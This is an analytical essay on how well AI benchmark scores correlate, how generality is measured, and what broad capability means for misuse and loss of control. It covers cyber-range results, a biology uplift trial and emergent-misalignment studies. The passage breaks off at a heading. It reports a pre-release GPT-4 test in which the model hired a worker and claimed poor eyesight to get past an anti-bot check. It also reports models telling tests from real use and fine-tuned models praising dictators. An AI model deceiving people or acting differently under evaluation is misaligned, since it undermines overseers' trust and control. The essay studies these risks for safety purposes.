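| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
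| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He says the peak occurred because every laboratory in 2023 was training larger models on more text, so the models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Later, laboratories began to specialize. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

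The explanation is plausible, but the last row can't support it. For a single correlation of 0.43 measured on four models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to almost 1. Parallel analysis doesn't work with so few models, and Krakauer says his evidence for a second factor in that period is only descriptive. He reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component, which is impossible on the scale used here because four tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component takes 64% of it, leaving only 1.44. The error probably comes from a common small-sample adjustment, which would turn a true value of about 1.41 into 1.88.

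The fall between the two middle periods is better supported. With a fifth test added, on graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Each period is short, so general improvement in newer models can't explain much of the fall. But the models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and some of the tests were becoming too easy. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining small differences are partly luck, and correlations fall even if the abilities still rise together.

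Krakauer also thinks that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After he removed the first component from the five tests, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. This figure comes mostly from the calculation rather than from a trade-off between skills. All five tests had nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on at least one other. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics scores still tended to go with graduate science scores, and school arithmetic scores with programming scores.

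The August 2026 result is evidence against a lasting decline. By the formula, a 79% share on 12 tests corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78, far above 0.43. The two correlations come from different tests and models, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the general factor seems to have persisted after reasoning models were introduced, although it may be weaker than in 2023.

### Rising together is different from doing many things

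A correlation between test scores describes how the scores vary together across a group of models, not how broad any one model is. For example, five chess programs tested on openings, middlegames and endgames might have scores that correlate at 0.95, although none of the programs can do anything except play chess. Five assistants that each do 50 jobs at a professional level, with one slightly better at law and another at chemistry, might have scores that hardly correlate, even though each assistant is very broad.

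A weaker general factor therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming narrower. On Krakauer's general score, where 0 is the weakest model in the sample and 100 the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58 and o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, scored 100. He suggests that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim about the correlations between benchmarks. Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a similar way, but most people who discuss AGI want to know what one system can do, which these correlations don't measure.

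José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure a single system's generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how often the system succeeds at each level. The area under this curve is the system's capability. Its generality is higher when the curve drops sharply from success to failure than when successes and failures are spread over many levels.

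Suppose tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve half the tasks overall, so they have equal capability. But A is much more general, because it solves every task that is easy enough, whereas B fails some of the easiest tasks and solves some of the hardest. By this measure, a weak system can also be very general.

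Whether a model looks general depends on how researchers define difficulty. If a hard task is one that most people fail, a model that passes a law exam but can't count the objects in a picture looks specialised. The same model might look general if researchers define difficulty by what is hard for language models.

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues instead ask whether a system reaches a given standard on most cognitive tasks. This test is closer to the everyday meaning of breadth, since system A would fail it if most real jobs had a difficulty above 5. It doesn't measure whether scores on different tasks rise together, and it requires an agreed list of tasks.

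### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, supplies such a list. It sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives each of ten abilities up to ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
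| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled, but reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and three abilities did not improve at all. The benchmarks in most of the correlation studies mainly cover the abilities in the first four rows, so a strong general factor could appear in those studies even if long-term memory had not improved. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the table does not describe the newest models.

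*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding the scores, because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5, which scored zero on forming new memories, would score zero overall. That seems too harsh for a system that people use successfully every day, but a person who could form no new memories would struggle to keep most jobs. Whether the zero matters depends on how long the work lasts and whether other software can keep notes.

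*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough to meet it. Two systems with the same score could therefore pose very different risks.

To measure the pace of progress, researchers often prefer a single scale that can cover many years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model 167. An index like this works because scores on different tests mostly rise together. It is a reasonable measure of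 speed, but the 17-point rise from GPT-5 doesn't show which abilities improved.

### Uneven capability in 2026

Models that do very well on text can still have trouble with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests psychologists use to study human thinking. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box that was empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

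People did not have this problem. On pattern-completion puzzles, they scored 81% with pictures and 43% to 44% with strings of symbols, although these figures come from different groups of people and different puzzles. The models were also inconsistent. In three identical runs of the easy picture version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so one run could suggest it had the ability and another that it didn't.

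The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to expose a different weakness. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

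In September GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation considers 62.7% the fair score to compare with those of other companies' models. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

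The 37-point gap came from the software around the model, not from further training. The standard software is the right choice for comparing companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what a determined user could do with the model. Either way, a weakness that looked almost total in March had largely gone by September, so a list of things AI can't do is a poor basis for a long-term estimate of risk.

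### Predicting an ability that nobody has tested

Judging the pace of AI progress by a long list of successes involves double counting, which the correlations between tests help to correct. Krakauer uses effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent tests a set of correlated ones is equivalent to. For K tests whose correlations all equal r, it is K / (1 + (K − 1)r²). Ten exams with Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A model's tenth exam pass therefore adds very little information to the first two or three. But a large improvement on a few varied tests is a good reason to expect improvement on others.

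How good a reason depends on how strongly the new test correlates with general performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best guess for a model's score on the new test is r times its general score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the typical error is √(1 − r²). For a model whose general score is two standard deviations above average, this gives:

| Correlation with the general score | Best guess | 95% range |
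|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 |
| 0.09 | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.1 |

If the correlation is 0.9, the model is almost certainly better than average at the new task, but if it is 0.4, the model could easily be worse than average. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the picture version of their pattern puzzle had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of abstract visual puzzles. The 0.87 figure comes from only six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Still, it makes sense that a similar test would predict scores better than a general average.

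To test prediction directly, Kearns hid one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weaker 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the hidden task, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The squared error averaged 1.2 on his transformed scale, compared with 3.6 when predicting from model size alone. But the error varied widely by task, from 0.08 for answering questions about a table of penguins to 5.9 for working out when someone was free to visit a place.

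Even this was easier than predicting a truly untested ability, because Kearns already knew how most of the models did on the hidden task and was predicting for models of the same general kind. *CogBattery* (2026) sets a stricter test with 54 models in 23 families. It leaves out one whole family at a time, since models in the same family share much of their training.

Until someone tests models on a task, researchers can only guess its correlation with the general score from similar tasks. Even a perfect correlation would only predict how models rank, so a company still would not know whether the best one can do the task at all, especially when an ability seems to appear suddenly. In March 2026, a general score could perhaps have predicted the ranking on ARC-AGI-3, but not that the best leading model would score only 0.5%, or that the figure would pass 60% within six months.

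A jump in a model's general score is therefore a good reason to run new tests for dangerous abilities, including ones its developers never meant to improve. The score can't replace those tests, because two models with the same general score may differ on the one skill an attacker lacks, and a company can find that out only by measuring that skill.

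## 2023 to 2026: broad capability and deliberate misuse

Someone planning an attack may lack several of the skills it requires. To steal research from a company's computers, an attacker has to find a way in, understand unfamiliar systems, write programs and keep the plan going when something fails. Excelling at three of these is of little use without the fourth. Many harmful projects are like this, so a model that can help with every part could be much more dangerous than one that is equally good at only one part.

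### Five skills and one attacker

Suppose a harmful project needs five skills, and a model has each of them with probability one half. If the skills are independent, the chance that a model has all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If they always come together, a model has either all five or none, so the chance is 50%. The average model has two and a half skills in both cases, so a developer could not tell the cases apart from average scores alone. The strong correlations between models' test scores suggest that real models are closer to the second case, at least for written work.

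But this assumes that the attacker contributes nothing. People can learn a missing skill, hire someone who has it, or use a narrow program. The table shows how the chance of success changes if the attacker can make up for some of the gaps, whichever they are:

| Missing skills the attacker can supply | Chance of success if skills are independent | Chance if they always come together |
|---|---|---|
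| None | 3% | 50% |
| One | 19% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 50% |
| Three | 81% | 50% |

An attacker with none of the five skills is 16 times as likely to succeed when a model has either all of them or none as when the skills are independent. An attacker who can supply any three missing skills does better when they are independent, because a model that lacks all five leaves too much to do. The argument therefore applies mainly to people with few skills and little help, and much less to a well-staffed group.

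Attackers can also use more than one model. With three models whose skills are all independent, each skill has a 7 in 8 chance of being in at least one of them, so the attacker gets all five skills 51% of the time. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices.

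Organised groups can assemble the skills without AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. People who work on biological risks often cite the attack because they fear AI could make similar attacks easier for such groups.

Some projects also need a skill that a chatbot can't supply, such as laboratory work. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of assembling the other five skills and a 10% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. The overall chance is then 5%, and a model with all five skills could raise it only to 10%, unless its advice also improved the laboratory work.

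### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The argument is easiest to test on computer attacks, because they need no laboratory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on them since it was founded in 2023. Its simpler exercises each test a particular skill, such as finding one weakness in a program. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises of this kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

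AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI reported on a harder network, Zero Energy, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

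| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average of 16 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
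| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The long attacks separated the models more clearly than the easier single-skill exercises did. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed over 85% of AISI's "apprentice" exercises, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern when it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on isolated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no better at evading detection. On attacks with several stages, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

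One would expect this pattern if a single missing skill stops an attack, but greater reliability could also produce it without any new skill. A model with a 96.3% chance of passing each of 32 steps will finish 30% of its attacks, and one with a 98.4% chance will finish 60%. That small difference in reliability would be enough to explain the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

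Opus 4.6 fits this explanation less well. If every step were equally hard and a failure ended the attack, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attacks, and it would finish none of ten about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, which is weak evidence that particular steps were stopping it.

GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, is another possible case. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it matched Opus 4.6 on single-skill exercises at every difficulty level. In The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

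### The harder network

The Last Ones had no defenders, and its designers had planted weaknesses in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route for an attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

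Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reservations about the results. The models' safeguards were off, the network was small, and nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to gain on their own. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

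Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a good security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's tests on real software and devices offer some reassurance, because neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the hardest challenges, though Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges overall, compared with 34 for Sol.

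These tests measure what a model can do alone, whereas uplift is how much more a person can do with the model's help. A model that completes The Last Ones might help an amateur a great deal and an experienced criminal only a little, but AISI did not measure uplift for either. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but "assisted" could mean anything from improving the wording of an email to carrying out most of the attack.

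### Skills that nobody set out to train

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The change was abrupt. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned that one model could both produce the separate parts of an attack and join them into a complete one.

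Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, because the company has not published the training data. The word "explicitly" also does not rule out security problems among the programming examples. Still, the account is plausible, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same work as finding one to exploit. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that the company's Astra model had advanced significantly in both programming and cybersecurity.

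This is good evidence that improving one skill can improve a closely related dangerous one. It's much weaker evidence that breadth in general does so, because nobody has shown that learning French or tax law makes a model better at hacking. A model trained only to write software might have acquired the same abilities.

### What defenders gain

The same improvements also help people who protect computers. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software to see whether it crashes. When fuzzers first appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now an important tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too in the long run, though attackers may have the advantage at first.

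One reason for the delay is that finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Most had been found recently, so that share is weak evidence of how many will remain unpatched. But someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker may need only one flaw that a company has missed.

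Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and software developers. AISI estimates that the best freely available models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can run a similar model on their own machines without safeguards.

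An attack that requires several skills also gives defenders more chances to stop it, since blocking any essential step may be enough. Haigh's advice includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, fixing flaws within hours, and being able to isolate computers that an attacker has reached. He says this advice isn't new but has become more urgent. Zero Energy didn't test how well a human team could carry out these measures.

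### The trial with 153 novices

Biology is a better test of whether physical work remains the limit. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that AI could lower several barriers at once by helping with planning, technical reading, troubleshooting and coordination. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or making a dangerous pathogen on its own. The more immediate question is how much AI helps people do either.

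The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

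The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, running from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial therefore can't rule out either a serious disadvantage or a substantial benefit from using language models. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

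Language models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

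The weakest skill seems to have set the limit here. Only 12 of the 77 people with language models completed the cloning task, which involves assembling DNA, so doing better at cell culture could do little to raise the number who finished every task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

Participants also had trouble before the hands-on work began. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before the laboratory part of the cloning task, each person had to choose materials and a method, which required only analysis. The original count recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination that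 could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, a much higher rate than the original 12 of 77, or 16%.

The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, part of what looked like a physical barrier was a limit in the models' ability, and limits of that kind tend to shrink as newer models are released.

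*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by another group from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, goes further. It argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the group without language models managed the cell culture task, better than the researchers had expected, but hardly anyone in either group finished all three core tasks.

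The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and used models that are now well over a year old. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't establish what late-2026 models would do.

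Developers are more worried about people who already have skills and money. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the company's judgement, not a trial result. If it is right, breadth may matter less than the five-skill example suggests, because a well-resourced group can hire people for the easy parts and gains most from a model that is very good at what its own scientists find hardest.

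### Specialised biological models

Some of the relevant AI systems are narrow. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) distinguishes chatbots and agents from biological tools such as AlphaFold, and describes the tools as producing genetic sequences instead of text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The viruses do not infect people, but they show that a narrow model can produce a working design for a new virus.

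A specialised model is dangerous mainly because it could help an expert design something worse than what already exists. A model such as Evo would be little use to someone who didn't know what to ask for and couldn't recognise a promising design, make it or test it. A general-purpose model is less likely to produce the best design, but it can explain an unfamiliar method, find an error and suggest what to try next, so its main danger is that more people could attempt such a project.

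General-purpose and narrow models can also be combined. An agent that writes code and uses other software could operate a biological design tool for someone who doesn't know how. Breadth would then matter even if only the design tool had the dangerous specialist capability, because the general-purpose model would supply the skills needed to use it.

A rule that covered only general-purpose models or only biological tools would therefore miss part of the risk. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model can design new viruses with good enough biological data, so the computing power used in training is a poor guide to this danger.

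Defenders gain from both kinds here too. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. But vaccines take time to make and distribute, so defenders can be too late even if they learn as fast as attackers.

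### Choosing what to test before release

When a model develops a dangerous skill as a by-product, the company has to suspect the skill exists before it can test for it. Anthropic did test Mythos Preview for hacking, but the description it had published of its previous model only a month earlier would have given little indication of what the tests found.

Choosing what to test is much harder when a model can combine skills. A developer with a list of 20 skills can test each one separately, but there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them, which is too many to test. Evaluators therefore pick a few plausible harmful projects and test those from beginning to end, as AISI does with its simulated networks. Projects that nobody thought of go untested, even if the model has all the skills to carry them out.

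Tests of whole projects also take a long time. Zero Energy took five months to build and may already be so easy that it can't distinguish the best models from one another. The trial with novices ended in August 2025, but Hong and colleagues published it the following February, when companies were already selling newer models. Results can become outdated even for the same model. The second version of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed twice as many attacks as the first, and it also completed another simulated network that the first had not.

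Quick written tests are easier to repeat, but they may not predict what a person can do with the model's help. The models in the novice trial had done well on biology tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and estimates of actual risk. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

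A sharp rise in a model's programming scores is a reason to test whether it can hack. Removing that ability is harder than testing for it, because a model that couldn't recognise an exploitable flaw would also be worse at fixing one.

In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Such filters restrict what a customer can do without changing what the model has learned, and they work only while the company controls access. If a company discovers an unintended and dangerous ability in its model six months after release, a model that anyone can download may already have the same ability.

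## 2025 to 2026: broad capability and loss of control

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. In a loss-of-control scenario, the person may want something harmless, such as a high score on a test, while the AI system pursues it in ways that nobody can readily stop. AlphaZero also pursues a goal better than any human, but hardly anyone worries that it will escape human control.

AlphaZero's Go network receives a board position and chooses a move. Nothing in the input represents the computer it runs on, the people who operate it or the switch that turns it off, so its search can't find a plan that involves them. With a thousand times more computing power, the program would examine more sequences of moves, but every sequence would still end in a Go position.

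A Go program that takes territory and keeps its groups alive shows a harmless version of the behaviour that worries people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a related mathematical result from 2021 that, for agents that learn from rewards, keeping many options open is the best strategy under most possible rewards. The same tendency to keep options open would matter much more in a system whose options included money, computers and other people's accounts.

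### What else a system would need

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts don't agree on exactly which abilities the first condition requires, but these come up often:

| Ability | What the system would need it for | AlphaZero's nearest equivalent |
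|---|---|---|
| Modelling people | Predicting what its operators will notice, believe or allow | Predicting the opponent's moves |
| Knowledge of its own situation | Telling a test from real use | None |
| Long plans | Continuing toward a goal when a step fails | Looking ahead within one game |
| Acting through tools | Running programs, sending messages, spending money | Placing a stone |
| Copying itself | Continuing to run after its operators shut down one copy | None |

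A system would have to combine several of these skills over a long period. Breadth therefore matters for the same reason as in misuse, where one missing skill can stop an attack. An AI system acting alone resembles an attacker who can't supply any of the skills a model lacks, and the model's breadth mattered most for that kind of attacker. The comparison isn't exact, because a system can sometimes get help from people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a test before GPT-4's release in which the model got past a check meant to block automated programs by hiring an online worker and pretending to be a person with poor eyesight.

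Autonomy is separate from breadth, since a self-driving car is more autonomous than a chatbot that can discuss any subject. A program doesn't need intelligence to get out of control. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, and it disabled thousands of machines because it spread much faster than he had intended. But the worm could not adapt when people began to remove it.

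Breadth and autonomy often increase together because they depend on some of the same skills. A model that can read a manual and write code can operate most software without an engineer building a special connection, and companies sell agents that do this. How much harm an agent could do still depends on its owner's choices. The factors Bengio and colleagues list are the importance of the systems the agent works with, the resources it can reach, and the actions it may take. For example, a company can withhold internet access from a model without reducing its range of skills.

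Withholding permissions works less well if the system can use the remaining ones in ways the company did not foresee. With access to email, a narrow scheduling program can propose a meeting, but a general-purpose model could also ask a colleague for a password. Broader capability therefore makes it harder to know what a system could do with a given permission.

### One bad habit and its effects elsewhere

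A capable system with many permissions may still do what its operators want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a small amount of bad training could change a model's behavior far outside the subject of that training. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, and the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). A model is "misaligned" if it behaves in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. Researchers call the spread of such behavior beyond the subject of the training "emergent misalignment".

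For comparison, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nearly the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change in behavior, and the purpose implied by the surrounding text seems to have mattered.

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. By this measure, 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to the model's general behavior.

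One explanation is that training examples serve as evidence about what kind of character is answering. A likelihood ratio shows how this could work, although training doesn't literally calculate one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 99. A malicious character would give an unsuspecting user flawed code 60% of the time, and a helpful one would do so 2% of the time. The ratio is 30, so two such examples raise the probability of a malicious character from 1% to about 90%. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would supply it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the examples change little. The model uses the same character to answer questions about medicine and politics, so the change appears there too.

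The rival explanation is that the breadth is a by-product of training. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights help the model write flawed code, and some of those weights also affect its other behaviour.

Several studies have found something like a character inside the networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies a pattern of internal activity that makes a model more misaligned when researchers strengthen it. The training documents that activate the pattern most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona".

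In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models that anyone can download. Bad fine-tuning strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By strengthening individual patterns, they could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers. They could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal rates of misalignment.

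Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He had a model process the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity should then reflect how the speaker was described. These differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When he removed the shared part throughout a later bad fine-tune, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared part to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

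This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on a character the model already has. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the drop to zero may have come from blocking the effects of the training as a whole. Nadaf tested only one fairly small model, and he did not reproduce the original contrast in its answers. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on flawed code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when trained on the classroom version. He found the expected difference only in a measurement of the first training step, where it was small.

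Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helped to predict which answers would become misaligned. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on human-written documents, but they did cause it with artificial questions and answers based on the same documents. Ordinary web pages may therefore pose less of this risk than the question-and-answer examples companies use to turn a model into an assistant.

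According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), other researchers have argued that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment limited to one task. If someone trained AlphaZero to play one terrible opening, it might start playing other openings badly, but it could not give dangerous medical advice. A fault in a general-purpose model can spread to every subject the model covers. The effects of good training can presumably spread in the same way, and developers rely on this when they teach a model to refuse a few kinds of harmful request and hope it will refuse others.

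### The Hugging Face incident

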